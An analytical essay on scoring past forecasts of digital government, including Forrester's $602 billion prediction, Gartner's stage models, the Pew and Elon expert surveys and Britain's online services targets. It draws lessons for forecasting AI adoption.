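# What past forecasts of digital government transformation teach about forecasting AI adoption

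## What e-government forecasts were about and how they can be scored

E-government, now often called digital government, is the use of internet technology by public bodies to provide information and services and to run their own work. Between about 1995 and 2015, governments, research firms and academics published many forecasts that public services would move online and cost less, and that the internet would eventually change the structure of the state. Governments and consultants now publish similar forecasts about artificial intelligence. The dates in the older forecasts have passed, so anyone can check them, but the result depends heavily on exactly what each forecast was about.

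### From the 1993 reform plan to "digital by default"

The idea took hold in the United States in 1993, when a task force under Vice President Al Gore, the National Performance Review, spent six months looking for ways to make the federal government cheaper and better. The task force made some 380 major recommendations and projected savings of $108 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Performance Review and Other Government Reform Initiatives*. A companion volume, *Reengineering Through Information Technology* (1993), described an "electronic government" modelled on the cash machine. Citizens would draw benefits with a plastic card and get information from kiosks, a single toll-free number or a home computer. The volume also warned agencies not to "simply automate existing practices". Gore's staff thought of the internet mainly as a network for electronic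 mail, library catalogues and databases. In the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Business of Government Stories* (2020), a member of the team recalled striking "the spiderweb" from the draft.

Agencies put up their own websites over the next few years, and by 2000 the federal government had added FirstGov, a portal that searched across all of them. The National Research Council's *Information Technology Research, Innovation, and E-Government* (2002) cited a count of more than 1,300 federal e-government initiatives. It also cited a survey of cities and counties in which only about half replied, and over 80 percent of those had a website.

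Governments published national strategies with target dates at about the same time. Gauld (2006) compared four countries in *E-government*. Australia's government promised in 1997 to put all appropriate federal services online by December 2001, and Britain's made a similar promise for 2005. New Zealand's published its first strategy in April 2001 and added two years later that the internet would have transformed how government operated by 2010. In the 2010s several governments, including Britain's, adopted "digital by default" programmes, which made online services the norm and counters and paper forms the exception.

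The vocabulary shifted over time from e-government to digital government. In 2014 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defined e-government as the use of these technologies "as a tool to achieve better government", and digital government as their use within a wider modernisation strategy "to create public value". The terms differ in aim, which is hard to measure, so treating them as one does little harm.

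The accuracy of a spending forecast can depend heavily on how broadly e-government is defined. The National Research Council's committee compared two estimates. Gartner, a research firm, estimated that federal, state and local governments spent roughly $1.5 billion on e-government in 2000 and projected more than $6.2 billion for 2005. Input, a rival firm, put spending in 2000 at about $7.2 billion, already more than Gartner's projection for 2005. The firms were probably counting different things, so neither was necessarily wrong, but nobody can call Gartner's forecast right or wrong without first choosing a definition.

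### Five quantities under one word

Gauld quotes a description that President George W. Bush gave in 2002, in which e-government makes it easy to deal with the state, saves taxpayers money and streamlines communication. A government could manage any one of these and fail at the others. The forecasts of the period ran together at least five quantities:

| Quantity | What one counts | A dated statement about it | Source |
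|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | The share of services, or of staff, with a digital tool on offer, whether or not anyone uses it | Australia: all appropriate federal services online by December 2001 | Gauld |
| Uptake | The share of transactions, citizens or staff that actually use the tool | United States: about 75% of public transactions electronic by 2000 | National Performance Review |
| Delivery of systems | Whether a project produces a working system, when, and at what cost | United States: integrated tax filing, reporting and payment by January 1997 | National Performance Review |
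| Productivity | Whether staff time saved becomes more output, better service or lower spending | Britain: over 84,000 fewer civil service posts by 2008 | Gauld |
| Reorganisation | A change in an agency's structure, staffing or legal procedure, as opposed to the same procedure on a screen | New Zealand: the operation of government transformed by 2010 | Gauld |

Availability, use and time savings depend on one another up to a point. People cannot use a service that is not offered, and an agency saves little time on a channel that few people use. But success with one does not ensure success with the next, and tax returns show how much the results can differ.

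Suppose a tax agency puts its income tax form on a website that every taxpayer can reach. Availability rises to 100% on the day the site opens, and uptake grows over some years as taxpayers switch. The agency has delivered its system, well or badly. Its clerks no longer type in figures from paper, which saves hours but may not reduce spending. Taxpayers still gather their wage slips and bank statements, work out what they owe and send in a declaration, much of which repeats what employers and banks have already told the agency. The law on who does the calculation has not changed, so by that measure there has been no reorganisation.

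Something close to this example happened in the United States. Gore's staff pointed out in 1993 that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, already had the information to compute the tax of about 60 million filers. They proposed that it do so and send each of them a statement, and they asked the Treasury to eliminate or reduce routine returns by January 1998. In July 1998, the U.S. Congress passed *105th Congress Public Law 206*. In Section 2001, Congress set a goal of receiving at least 80 percent of tax and information returns electronically by 2007. In Section 2004, it directed the Treasury to develop procedures for a return-free system, under which "appropriate individuals" would not have to file, for tax years after 2007.

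The IRS's *2026 Filing season statistics* (2026) show that 140.2 million of the 143.7 million individual returns received by 1 May 2026, or 97.6%, were filed electronically. The return-free system never arrived. Congress repealed section 2004 in 2019, and the IRS now describes the repealed section as a duty to study the possibility of such a system, although the 1998 text ordered more than that. The compiled text of the *Internal Revenue Service Restructuring and Reform Act of 1998* still contains the 80% goal for 2007, but has only a one-line note of repeal in place of section 2004.

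The Congressional Research Service lists the overhaul of the IRS's structure among the real achievements of those years. But Congress ordered that overhaul in the same statute that set the e-filing goal, so mass online filing can hardly have caused it. A reorganisation that merely happens in the same decade as the technology spreads does not confirm a forecast that the technology will cause one.

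This problem is worse for productivity. Gauld reports a claim that by 1998 information technology had cut the federal workforce by 351,000 people and saved $137 billion. But President Clinton had moved to eliminate 100,000 federal posts soon after taking office in January 1993, before Gore's task force reported, and the task force then recommended a wide range of management reforms. It is therefore very hard to tell how much of the fall was due to computers.

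### Predictions, targets, business cases and stage models

The statements that people later quote as forecasts were often something else when their authors wrote them, and the authors took on different commitments.

A prediction is a claim about what will happen, and it is wrong if that doesn't happen. Gartner's spending figure is a prediction, and the figure of 75% of public transactions appears to be one too. Gore's staff attributed the 75% estimate to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget agency, and took it from the annual report for 1989 of the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. The estimate is therefore older than the public web. By 1993 the staff were using it as one reason to build information technology into all federal work.

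A missed government target is weaker evidence about anyone's forecasting skill than a missed prediction, because a government that sets a target is committing to try. In the 1998 statute, 80 percent "should be the goal", and a legislator could vote for that goal while doubting it would be met. A target may be missed because officials misjudged the public, because they made too little effort, or because nobody believed the number in the first place. Governments also have some control over whether they meet their own targets. The word "appropriate" in the Australian promise, for example, let officials decide which services counted. Gore (1997), in *Report of the National Performance Review*, left less room for interpretation with a chapter title that called for all federal payments to be made by electronic transfer by 1999. Targets are still worth scoring because other people planned around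 them.

A business case is a conditional forecast that if an agency spends a certain amount, it will get certain benefits by a certain date. In 2014 the OECD asked governments to prepare one for every project above a certain budget, setting out the expected economic, social and political benefits. In a typical example from the 1993 volume, a Mitre Corporation feasibility study estimated that a single system of wage reporting could save participating agencies $1.7 billion and private employers $13.5 billion over the life of the system. Whoever signs a business case is answerable for the cost, the date and the benefits only if the project goes ahead. If the agency cancels it, the claimed benefits are never tested. Even when the system works, measuring the saving requires knowing what the agency would have spent without it, which nobody can observe.

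A stage model is a claim about the order in which e-government develops. In the well-known version that Layne and Lee published in 2001, as Gauld summarises it, governments first put information online, then add transactions, then link local agencies to central ones, and finally join up services across departments so thoroughly that the public no longer notices the boundaries. Gauld judged in 2006 that most of the world's governments had reached at least the first phase and many the second, but that even Australia, which international studies ranked among the leaders, was mostly still planning and piloting the later ones. As a forecast, the model implies only that integration comes last, and perhaps that it will happen. It gives no dates, so even a country that stayed in the second phase for thirty years would not contradict it.

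### Measuring the error

A statement can be scored only if it specifies a quantity, a population to count it over, a level and a date. The American e-filing goal specifies all four. The New Zealand statement about 2010 has a date, but "transformed" has no level, so an official could as easily defend it as deny it. The 75% forecast has a level and a date, but its population is poorly defined. The 1993 volume gives no list of public transactions, and it is unclear whether a telephone call or a direct deposit would count as electronic.

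Some forecasts can be scored only roughly. In New Zealand's 2001 strategy, the internet was to be "the dominant means" of access to government by 2004. Gauld reports that the government's 2004 progress review found it had become "a dominant means", particularly for people working in government, but that only around 28% of the general public regularly used it to deal with the state. If "dominant" means more than half, the forecast was at least 22 percentage points too high. But the 28% is a share of people, and the strategy seems to concern a share of contacts, so this comparison is a rough guide at best.

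For statements that pass the test, two measures do most of the work:

- *Error in level* is the forecast level minus the actual level on the forecast date. A positive number means that the forecaster expected too much.
- *Error in date* is the stretch factor: the time a result actually took divided by the time forecast for it, with both running from the day of the forecast. A factor of 1 is punctual and a factor of 2 means twice as long.

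The usual convention for costs is the opposite. A cost overrun is actual minus budgeted cost, as a percentage of the budget, so a positive number means the project went over budget.

An invented example illustrates the two measures. In January 2000 a licensing office predicts that 60% of driving licence renewals will take place online by January 2004. The share in January 2004 is 24%, so the error in level is 60 − 24 = 36 percentage points. The share reaches 60% in January 2010, ten years after the forecast instead of four, so the stretch factor is 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5. Someone checking in January 2009, with the share still below 60%, could have concluded only that the factor was above 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25. Until a forecast comes true, it gives only a lower bound on the stretch factor, and if it never does, the factor is not finite.

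The choice of population can change these scores a lot. Suppose the office handles a million renewals a year, 240,000 of them online, and 400,000 drivers have to come in for a new photograph. If the office excludes those drivers because they could not have renewed online, the online share becomes 240,000 out of 600,000, or 40%. The error falls from 36 points to 20, even though no more people have used the website. Either count is defensible, but the score is misleading if the forecaster meant one and the statistician uses the other.

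It helps to report both the timing error and the level error because uptake tends to follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, steep in the middle and slow again near its ceiling. On the steep part, where the share might rise 15 points a year, a forecast that is two years out on timing will be 30 points out on level, which looks like a serious failure. Near the ceiling, where the share might rise one point a year, the same timing error produces a level error of only two points, which few people will notice.

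### Why 1995 to 2015

The target dates in the statements above run from 1997 to 2010, so all of them have passed. The American plans of 1993 are included because their target dates fall within this period. There has also been time for late results to appear. A five-year forecast made in 2000 would have come true in 2015 with a stretch factor of 3, and in 2025 with a factor of 5. Scoring is also easier because many governments started from almost nothing at about the same time and wrote their expectations down.

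Reorganisation is harder to score than availability or uptake. *Transforming E-Government Knowledge through Public Management Research* (2009) observed that people usually expected e-government to bring "transformation", while researchers often found incremental change that left existing institutions in place. One explanation it offered was that a technology's deeper effects come long after the technology arrives. A reorganisation that has not appeared within a fixed window could therefore still happen later. The record is long enough to give a stretch factor for availability and uptake in most cases, but for reorganisation it will often give only a lower bound, which rises slightly each year the change does not appear.

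## How the forecasts of 1995 to 2015 were produced

Forecasters of the period mostly interviewed officials, sorted government websites into stages, polled experts, or reasoned from the growth of online shopping. Many mixed these methods, and figures from one setting often appeared in another without their caveats.

### Interviewing the early starters

In August 2000 Forrester Research, an American firm that sells technology forecasts, published a report by its analyst Jeremy Sharrard called *Sizing US eGovernment*. In its announcement, *By 2006, US Government Will Collect $602 Billion Over The Net*, Forrester predicted that federal, state and local governments would collect 15% of their taxes and fees online by 2006. It also predicted 333 million online submissions, 137 million of them to state governments, and almost 14,000 online applications, most of them run by the country's 35,000 cities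 and towns. Forrester expected governments to experiment with simple services for two years and link their departments' systems between 2002 and 2005. From 2005, it expected new laws to drive a "reinvention" of the agencies.

Sharrard based the forecast on interviews with people at 45 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Study predicts e-government will gain momentum* (2000). Forrester describes the interviewees as chief information officers and other e-government heads at governments that had already begun such work, and also lists five foreign governments.

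Choosing people this way produces selection bias, which arises when the way a researcher picks a sample is related to what the researcher wants to measure. Suppose that 100 of a hypothetical country's 1,000 agencies have started on e-government. In six years, these starters will have 60% of their transactions online and the other 900 agencies will have 10%, so the average across all agencies will be 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%. A researcher who interviews 45 starters will get an estimate of about 60%, and interviewing all 100 would not correct it.

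Forrester knew that starters were rare, since it expected 90% of cities and towns to offer nothing online until 2002. Sharrard seems to have corrected for this at least partly. Even if all 14,000 applications belonged to cities and towns, there would be only two for every five cities and towns. An analyst who took the keenest officials as typical would probably have projected more. The interviews were a weaker guide to demand. Sharrard said that users "see the value of online government and want those services now", but Forrester lists only officials among the people interviewed.

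The $602 billion is the easiest item to score, because most of the money went through one federal system. The Electronic Federal Tax Payment System (EFTPS) took its first payment in November 1996. In June 2001, businesses still paid by push-button telephone or through software on their own computers, and the web version was a pilot (GCN, *E-Pay*, 2001). The federal government opened the website to all taxpayers that September (IRS, 2001). The pilot had collected $1.9 billion over a year by then (HeraldNet, *IRS sets up a Web site for taxpayers to pay bill*).

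The result therefore depends on whether paying a tax by telephone counts as paying online. The Financial Management Service, the Treasury bureau that collected the money, published figures that separate some of the payment channels. The total for 2000 comes from the IRS's *Electronic Federal Tax Payment System Experiences Record Year* (2001). Bratcher gave another breakdown for fiscal 2005 in a plenary talk on federal cash management.

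| What counts as online | Amount | Period | Share of $602 billion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any electronic payment of corporate withholding tax | Nearly $750 billion | Fiscal 1997 | 125% | Financial Management Service (2003) |
| Any payment through EFTPS | Over $1.5 trillion | 2000 | 249% | IRS |
| Payment on the EFTPS website | $148.5 billion | 2004 | 25% | Financial Management Service (2005) |
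| Payment on the EFTPS website or on Pay.gov, a portal for other federal collections | $387 billion | Fiscal 2007 | 64% | Financial Management Service |
| The line "Internet Collections" alone | $2.3 billion | Fiscal 2005 | 0.4% | Bratcher |

If any electronic payment counts, the Treasury had passed $602 billion from one kind of tax three years before Forrester published. Forrester can hardly have meant that, since its headline referred to money collected "over the Net". Bratcher's $2.3 billion is too narrow. Taxpayers had already sent more than $26 billion through the EFTPS website in 2005 by late March, so the $2.3 billion must exclude that website.

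Counting web payments is the fairest way to read the forecast. Payments on the EFTPS website grew by about 36% a year between 2004 and fiscal 2007, which implies roughly $280 billion in 2006. Pay.gov adds something under $38 billion, for a federal total of perhaps $310 billion. States, counties and cities would have had to collect another $290 billion over the web to reach the forecast $602 billion. Even if they collected nothing, the miss was moderate, because at the same growth rate federal web collections alone would have reached $602 billion during 2008, a stretch factor of about 1.4.

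So the dollar forecast was fairly good, but not for the reason its author gave. Sharrard credited "an increasingly demanding and wired public". In 2000, however, EFTPS handled 63 million payments worth $1.5 trillion, or about $24,000 each, which is more than a household usually sends. IRS regulations of 1999 required any business with more than $200,000 in federal tax deposits to pay electronically, after the agency had repeatedly postponed a $50,000 threshold that businesses could not meet. In 2004 the Treasury began enrolling new businesses in advance, and it offered to refund an earlier penalty to those that then paid electronically on time for four quarters. The figures mostly record companies, many of them legally required to pay electronically, switching from one electronic channel to another. A forecast for driving licences, for example, would have been badly wrong if it had treated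 these figures as evidence of what ordinary citizens wanted.

The other items are harder to score. The IRS received over 80 million returns electronically in fiscal 2006, which is 24% of the 333 million submissions Forrester forecast. Forrester also included permits, licences and business reports at every level of government, so the full figure is at least 24%. The 14,000 applications are hard to count because a city website with ten forms could be one application or ten.

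Forrester's timetable for integration looks optimistic. Financial Management Service's *U.S. Treasury and Illinois Department of Revenue Announce First in the Nation* (2007) reports that in January 2007 Illinois businesses became the first in the country able to pay state withholding tax and federal tax through one system, which was still a pilot. This is only one example, and joining a state to the federal government is harder than joining two departments of the same city. Forrester had also warned that old systems would slow things down. Its forecast of "reinvention" gives a start date but doesn't specify how much change to expect. IT World Canada's *From transition to transformation* judged e-government's first decade "much more transitional than transformational", but Forrester could reply that its forecast was for "2005 and beyond", with no end date.

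### How a classification of websites became a prediction

Forrester's three phases were a stage model with dates attached. The model that people repeated most came from Gartner, the research firm whose spending forecast appeared earlier. Joseph Wright, who had run the White House budget office under President Reagan, set it out for a Senate committee. The four phases, as Wright (2001), in *Testimony on E-Government and S.803*, described them, are:

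- *Presence*: the agency has a website with general information.
- *Interaction*: people can search the site and download forms, but must still visit an office to finish.
- *Transaction*: people can complete the whole task online, such as filing a tax return or renewing a licence.
- *Transformation*: the government organises its services around what the citizen is trying to do and no longer around the agency that provides them.

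This is a useful way to sort websites, but it becomes a forecast through three small steps, none of which looks like forecasting. The analyst first ranks the groups by difficulty, which is reasonable, because a site that takes payments needs everything a site with forms needs, plus identity checks. The analyst then treats the ranking as an order in time, so a town with a page of opening hours is described as being at an early stage rather than as having a simple website. Finally, the analyst adds a top stage that no site has reached yet. Wright described transformation through tools that had worked in private business, such as personalised portals and software for managing customer relations. He told the senators that it was "currently in the seed stage and will accelerate over the next five years". Nothing in the sorting of websites supports that timing.

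Wright's own figures show that use lagged far behind his classification. Of about 1,300 federal e-government initiatives, only 463 involved transactions, and the rest simply provided information. Gartner estimated that governments handled less than 1% of their transactions with the public online, despite having more than 10,000 websites. Yet Wright placed the states "solidly in the transaction phase". Both statements can be true, because a stage model classifies governments by what their websites can do, while the 1% measures uptake. A government can therefore reach the highest stage even if hardly anyone uses its online services. Wright's example of a state entering the transformation phase was Massachusetts, and the main evidence was that it had published a strategy.

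Wright and Forrester also meant different things by the top stage. Wright expected "virtual agencies" that "exist only in cyberspace": portals on subjects such as raising a child or paying for college that gather services from several departments. A government can build these without reorganising. Forrester expected lawmakers to ask why bodies such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health offered so many overlapping services, and then to consolidate, which would be a full reorganisation and leave a smaller state. Someone who read both documents in 2001 might have concluded that two informed sources agreed on transformation by about 2006, although they were predicting different changes.

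David Coursey and Donald Norris tested the models in 2008 against three surveys of American local governments. They found mostly informational websites with a few transactions and almost nothing from the higher stages, and concluded that the models neither described nor predicted what these governments were doing. A sequence that most governments never complete is of very little use to a planner trying to predict what comes next, even though the models set no dates and slow progress therefore doesn't disprove them.

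### Asking the experts

In autumn 2004 the Pew Internet & American Life Project and Elon University asked 1,286 people with a professional stake in the internet to rate how much it would change various institutions over the next decade, from 1 ("no change") to 10 ("radical change"). In Elon University's *The 2004 Survey*, news and publishing came first with an average of 8.46. Politics and government came fifth of eleven with 7.39, behind education, the workplace and medicine. Religion came last with 4.69.

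Nobody can score the experts' average of 7.39 because the scale has no unit. Two people who agreed about every fact in 2014 could still rate the change 4 and 9. The question also combined politics and government, so one respondent could have been thinking of election campaigns and another of the tax office. The average doesn't show whether the experts agreed, because it would still have been 7.39 if half had answered 10 and the other half had averaged 4.78.

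The scale also doesn't record the direction of change, and the written comments show that this mattered. Bob Metcalfe, who invented the Ethernet networking standard, wrote that governments "will tend toward democracy". Mack Reed of the Digital Government Research Center expected people without computers to get a shrinking share of the state's attention as money moved online. Michael Dahan of Ben Gurion University expected large effects in the Middle East and smaller ones in Western democracies. Philip Virgo, who ran a British parliamentary and industry group, thought radical change would not begin until late in the decade because suppliers needed years to make their products safe and usable. Virgo's comment is closest to a real forecast because it gives a mechanism and a rough date, which are lost when the responses are averaged.

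Only the ranking of sectors holds up. With an agreed measure of change, researchers could check whether news changed more than government, and few people would doubt that it did. But a ranking gives no dates or amounts, so it is of little use to an agency deciding how many service counters to close.

Pew and Elon later moved to statements that respondents could accept or reject. In 2009–10, 72% agreed that by 2020 online cooperation would make governments, businesses and non-profits "significantly more efficient and responsive", while 26% expected these bodies to keep their twentieth-century habits. This statement is better because it has a date and a direction, but it bundles several kinds of institution together and leaves "significantly" undefined. Elon University's *2005-2011 Predictions for Digital Life 2020* (2020) noted that government responsiveness had risen in most countries and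 that most Americans doubted the responsiveness of their elected officials, but it did not judge whether the forecast had come true. The organisers also pointed out that respondents had volunteered, so the percentages describe only the people who answered.

Stephen Downes, a Canadian government researcher and one of the respondents, predicted in 2010 that by 2020 the world would be well into replacing "industrial-age institutions with information-age ones". Interviewed in 2020, he was "surprised how slowly it has all happened" and thought it would take another ten years. If his revised date is right, the change will have taken 20 years instead of 10, a stretch factor of 2. He expected national organisations to change last, because they are centralised by nature.

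The same exercise was more accurate about equipment. In 2005–06, 56% of the experts agreed that by 2020 mobile communication would be available to anyone anywhere at very low cost. By 2020, about 93% of the world's population had at least 3G mobile coverage. The forecast was close on availability, but prices still varied enormously, and only 53.6% of people used the internet in 2019. Technology experts know how networks get built, but they have no similar advantage in judging how a ministry will behave.

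### Reasoning from online shopping

Many forecasts rested on an analogy with electronic commerce. Forrester made the analogy most explicitly, predicting that between 2002 and 2005 people would make online buying part of their daily lives and expect more from government, and that this would "force governments to respond". Wright made the same argument to the Senate, saying that citizens had grown used to superior service from companies and that government, which made up at least a quarter of the economy, lagged seriously behind.

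The first half of the argument was sound enough, since online shopping did spread, but "force" was too strong a word. A shop that neglects its website loses customers to its competitors, but a citizen who dislikes the licensing office's paper form cannot renew the licence elsewhere. Citizens can press an agency to change only through politics, which is slow and has to deal with many other complaints at the same time. Wright came close to admitting this when he said that the public sector had not given the internet the same priority "because it hasn't had to". He added that this was changing, citing a survey in which more than 60% of citizens and 80% of business users had gone online for government services or information. However, the 60% would include people who had only looked up an office's opening hours, and in the same testimony Gartner's figure for actual transactions was under 1%.

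The analogy with retail also left out obstacles that officials were naming at the time. Wright quoted Roger Baker, a former chief information officer at the Commerce Department, who said that "money isn't really a problem" and that no central authority existed to write a plan and carry it out. Wright also reported that a body coordinating electronic commerce among governments blamed policy more than technology. A retailer's chief executive can order its departments to share a customer database, but federal agencies had separate budgets and legal powers. The comparison gave forecasters no way to estimate how long those would take to align.

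### Who gained from a high number

Almost everyone who produced or repeated these forecasts had some reason to prefer a large figure. Officials who ran e-government programmes needed budgets, and Forrester interviewed only such officials. Ministers wanted targets that sounded ambitious. Research firms sold their reports to suppliers and agencies that wanted to know how big the market was, and Sharrard's advice to the federal government included an aggressive marketing campaign and more web partnerships with industry. Wright told the senators that he had sat on the boards of several companies developing e-government services for the federal government, and he broadly supported a bill that would have increased such work.

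Having an interest in a forecast does not prove that anyone distorted it, but the numbers did change as others repeated them. Within weeks of Forrester's report, Government Executive wrote that governments would "collect $602 billion in revenue" by 2006, omitting that this was only the 15% they would collect online. Read literally, the statement implied a collapse in American tax revenue. Wright repeated the $602 billion, the 333 million submissions and the 14,000 applications, but did not mention whom Forrester had interviewed or its warning that old systems would slow deployment. He gave $77.6 billion as the federal government's spending on information technology and, a page later, as the spending of government in general. He also wrote that spending would grow 4.4% a year, from $77.6 billion in 2000 to $101.1 billion in 2005, but those figures imply 5.4%.

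The largest claim in the testimony was that electronic commerce could save the government $100 billion over ten years, a projection from President George W. Bush's budget that Wright called "within reach". In support, he said that online filing, licensing and fee collection saved between $3 and $5.35 per transaction. At those rates, saving $10 billion a year would take 1.9 to 3.3 billion annual transactions. He also cited Forrester's forecast of 333 million submissions in 2006 across all levels of government, which would save $1.0 to $1.8 billion, less than a fifth of the $10 billion. The projection may have included other savings, such as cheaper purchasing.

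Commercial interest does not explain everything. Forrester had the same business model in 2005 as in 2000, but the one-year predictions for government technology that it published that January were far more modest and much easier to check. The difference was the one-year horizon, which was short enough for clients to remember what the firm had told them. Forrester expected federal e-government spending to grow by only 3% a year, from about $4 billion to $4.2 billion, because pay rises, the war in Iraq and homeland security left little room in budgets. It also predicted that there would be at least five new projects before September in which contractors bore the financial risk, and that Congress would extend a legal deadline. A footnote records that a vice-president of Tyler Technologies, which sold software to local governments, had expected more customers to choose its hosted version than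 did. Forrester still predicted 25% growth for that kind of service.

Longer-term forecasts rarely faced this kind of check. Bannister and Connolly, who later wrote about forecasting in *The future ain't what it used to be* (2020), observed in 2012 that governments, professionals and scholars tend to take up a new technology before they have fully exploited the old one. By the time a forecast about portals can be checked, the people who made it may be forecasting something else. openDemocracy's *Why has the Internet changed so little?* lists experts, politicians, officials, business leaders and journalists among those who predicted in the 1990s that the internet would transform the world. Because so many groups made the same prediction, few had much reason to go back and check whether it had come true.

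Socitm, a British association of public-sector technology managers, is an exception. In *Trend analysis*, Ferguson and Rebaza reviewed its annual trend reports from 2020 onwards and listed the hits and misses. They concluded that Socitm had got most things right but had "overestimated how quickly new technologies would be adopted". Their earlier edition gave virtual reality and artificial intelligence as examples of technologies that Socitm had correctly identified but that spread much more slowly than it expected. They did the grading themselves and gave no numbers to support it, so "most things right" deserves some caution. The admission about speed is more credible, because it runs against the interest of anyone who publishes forecasts. It also suggests that forecasters can be too optimistic about timing without having anything to sell, although Ferguson and Rebaza add that suppliers had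 often "expected (or hoped)" for even faster adoption. Socitm's largest miss was an underestimate. It published its 2020 report just before the Covid-19 pandemic, and the public and public services then accepted digital delivery much faster than it had foreseen.

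## Putting services online: targets, definitions and counts

Availability should be the easiest of the five quantities to forecast, because the government making the forecast also does the work. Britain is a good test case because, between 1997 and 2005, its government set percentage targets with deadlines and reported on them regularly, and an auditor repeatedly reviewed them. The government also changed what the percentages measured during that period.

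### The British target and its first revision

In October 1997 Prime Minister Tony Blair announced that within five years people would be able to carry out a quarter of their dealings with government electronically, by telephone, television or computer. According to Public Finance (2000), a magazine for public-sector accountants, the Modernising Government white paper of March 1999 set targets of 25% of transactions between citizens and government by 2002, 50% by 2005 and 100% by 2008. These were targets for capability, so a transaction made by posting a paper form still counted if an electronic route existed.

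Many departments had passed the 25% target before they changed anything, because telephone calls and automatic credit transfers counted as electronic. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, found in 1999 that departments had already "substantially met" the target, three years early. The Department of Social Security took 160 million telephone calls a year, so a department like it could score well with a minimal website. The auditors asked for separate targets for the web.

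In February 2000 Alex Allan, the "e-envoy" in charge of the programme, asked a conference of civil servants whether the government should redefine the targets or bring them forward. On 30 March, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the Cabinet Office minister Ian McCartney announced that Blair had decided to bring the date for the 100% target forward from 2008 to 2005. McCartney also announced that officials would measure progress by counting services instead of transactions.

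The switch from transactions to services probably mattered more than the new date. A measure based on transactions gives a busy service more weight than a quiet one, while a list of services counts each once. The National Audit Office's *Government on the internet* (2007) reports that about 3.7 million people a year used the online car tax service, while about 17,000 used the Highways Agency's email enquiry service. Counting services rewards a department for starting with whatever is simplest. Public Finance's *E-envoy pleads for private help* (2000) reports that Allan said in July 2000 that most online services so far were for businesses, partly because those were easier to put online. He also thought the 2005 deadline would be difficult.

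The definition still included services delivered by telephone. In an April 2000 debate (Hansard, 2000), the junior minister Graham Stringer said that a call centre counted if the person answering had all the available information to hand, "as opposed to just chatting about the information". Andrew Lansley, an opposition MP, objected that the public did not regard a call centre as electronic delivery. Stringer also said the target covered services "appropriate to electronic communications", which left officials the same room for judgement as "appropriate" did in the Australian promise. The rules in the Cabinet Office's *Autumn Performance Report 2005* (2005) still allowed call centres, digital television and kiosks. The Register's *UK forecasts 96% e-gov hit rate* (2004) reported that some services qualified because they had an email address and a phone number.

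### The scores

In January 2001 McCartney told MPs that 42% of services were online, "well in excess" of the interim target of 25%. But the target had been set as a share of dealings with government. Lansley noted that the figure a year earlier, in a report with a different structure, had been 36%, and asked why it had risen so little (Hansard, 2001). Nobody could have answered properly, because the 36% and the 42% did not measure the same thing.

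The later scores at least share a unit. Ministers reported most of them to Parliament, and the rest come from the National Audit Office's *Better Public Services through e-government* (2002) and Public Finance's *Full e-government not ready by 2005* (2004).

| Reported | Share of central services available electronically | Forecast given at the time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2001 | 42% | 73% by 2002, 100% by 2005 | Hansard |
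| November 2001 | 53% (274 of 520) | 74% by the end of 2002 | National Audit Office |
| October 2002 | 52% | None | Hansard |
| March 2003 | 54% | None | Hansard |
| June 2003 | 63% (for the end of 2002) | "On track" for 2005 | Hansard |
| January 2004 | 66% | None | Hansard |
| December 2004 | 75% | 96% by the end of 2005 | Public Finance |

The November 2001 forecast is the easiest to score. Departments expected to reach 74% by the end of 2002, only 13 months later, but reached 63%, an error of 11 percentage points. The share passed 74% at some point in 2004, which gives a stretch factor of between 2 and 2.8. This is a poor result for forecasters who knew their own project plans.

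The December 2004 forecast looked even bolder. Reaching 96% by the end of 2005 meant gaining 21 points in a year, when the average gain since January 2001 had been a little over 8 points a year. Extending that trend would have given about 84%. In December 2005, with only weeks to go, the Cabinet Office was still giving 96% as a forecast. In 2007 the auditors credited departments with "good progress" towards the target, which is weaker than finding that they met it.

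If the 96% figure was right, departments beat the trend by 12 points and had nearly finished by 2005 what the white paper had scheduled for 2008. But the British government was by then using a looser definition than the one it started with, and departments supplied the figures themselves in quarterly returns.

### A list that grew

The percentage of services online also depends on how many services are counted, and the British total kept changing. Lansley quoted 521 services from the government's report of January 2001. In April 2002 the National Audit Office's full report gave about 520 and its summary gave 524. The difference is trivial, since 274 services are 53% of one total and 52% of the other. By December 2004 the list had 657 entries, of which 26 were expected to miss the deadline, which gives the 96%. A technical note in the Cabinet Office's report of December 2005 gives 599, but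 this is probably an old figure that officials reprinted, because the note describes the key services as still "being identified" although the same report lists 37 of them.

The original list came from departments' own service agreements with the Treasury, according to a written answer in Hansard (2001). The Cabinet Office explained in its 2005 departmental report that the number of services had risen because departments had created new ones and split others up to match their business aims better.

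Splitting online services into more entries, or removing offline ones from the list, can raise the score without letting people do anything new online. Suppose a government lists 500 services and 250 of them are online, a score of 50%. Departments then split 50 of the online services into three entries each, so that "advice for motorists" becomes advice on learning to drive, on owning a car and on selling one. This adds 100 online entries and raises the score to 350 out of 600, or 58%. If officials then remove 50 paper-only services as unsuitable for the internet, the score rises to 350 out of 550, or 64%.

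If *A* of *N* services are online, and officials add *n* entries of which *a* are online, the score moves from *A*/*N* to (*A* + *a*)/(*N* + *n*). It rises whenever the share of new entries that are online (*a*/*n*) is larger than the share of old ones (*A*/*N*).

The rule gives upper and lower bounds on how much of the British improvement was real. Between November 2001 and December 2004, the list grew from 520 services to 657, and the number online rose from 274 to about 493. If officials removed nothing, 137 of the services on the 2004 list were new. If all the new services were online, then about 356 of the original 520 were too, or 68%. If none of them were, 95% of the original services were online. The share of the 2001 services that were online therefore rose by between 16 and 42 points, and the published rise of 22 points is compatible with either extreme.

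The evidence leans against deliberate padding of the list. The Cabinet Office gave new and split services as one of four reasons why some services would miss the deadline, so part of the list's growth was lowering the percentage online. The Register gave the example of the Environment Agency's monitoring of salmon catch returns, which did not exist when Blair set the target. Even so, comparing the 2001 and 2004 percentages requires checking both lists entry by entry.

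### Available and unused

Most of the 274 services online in November 2001 only provided information. One from the Ministry of Defence, for example, was a website about low-flying exercises by the Royal Air Force. Seven of the 274 paid out grants or benefits. In a 2002 report, the National Audit Office warned that departments could meet the target with services that citizens did not use, and that the government would then lose much of the benefit. It suggested adding measures of take-up. In a companion report the same year, it found that nobody at the centre of government collected data on how much people used government websites.

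The government added a usage goal to the target, which became 100% capability by 2005 "with key services achieving high levels of use". Ministers called the change an enhancement. Public Finance reported that the government had downgraded the 100% goal to an "aspiration" at the start of 2003.

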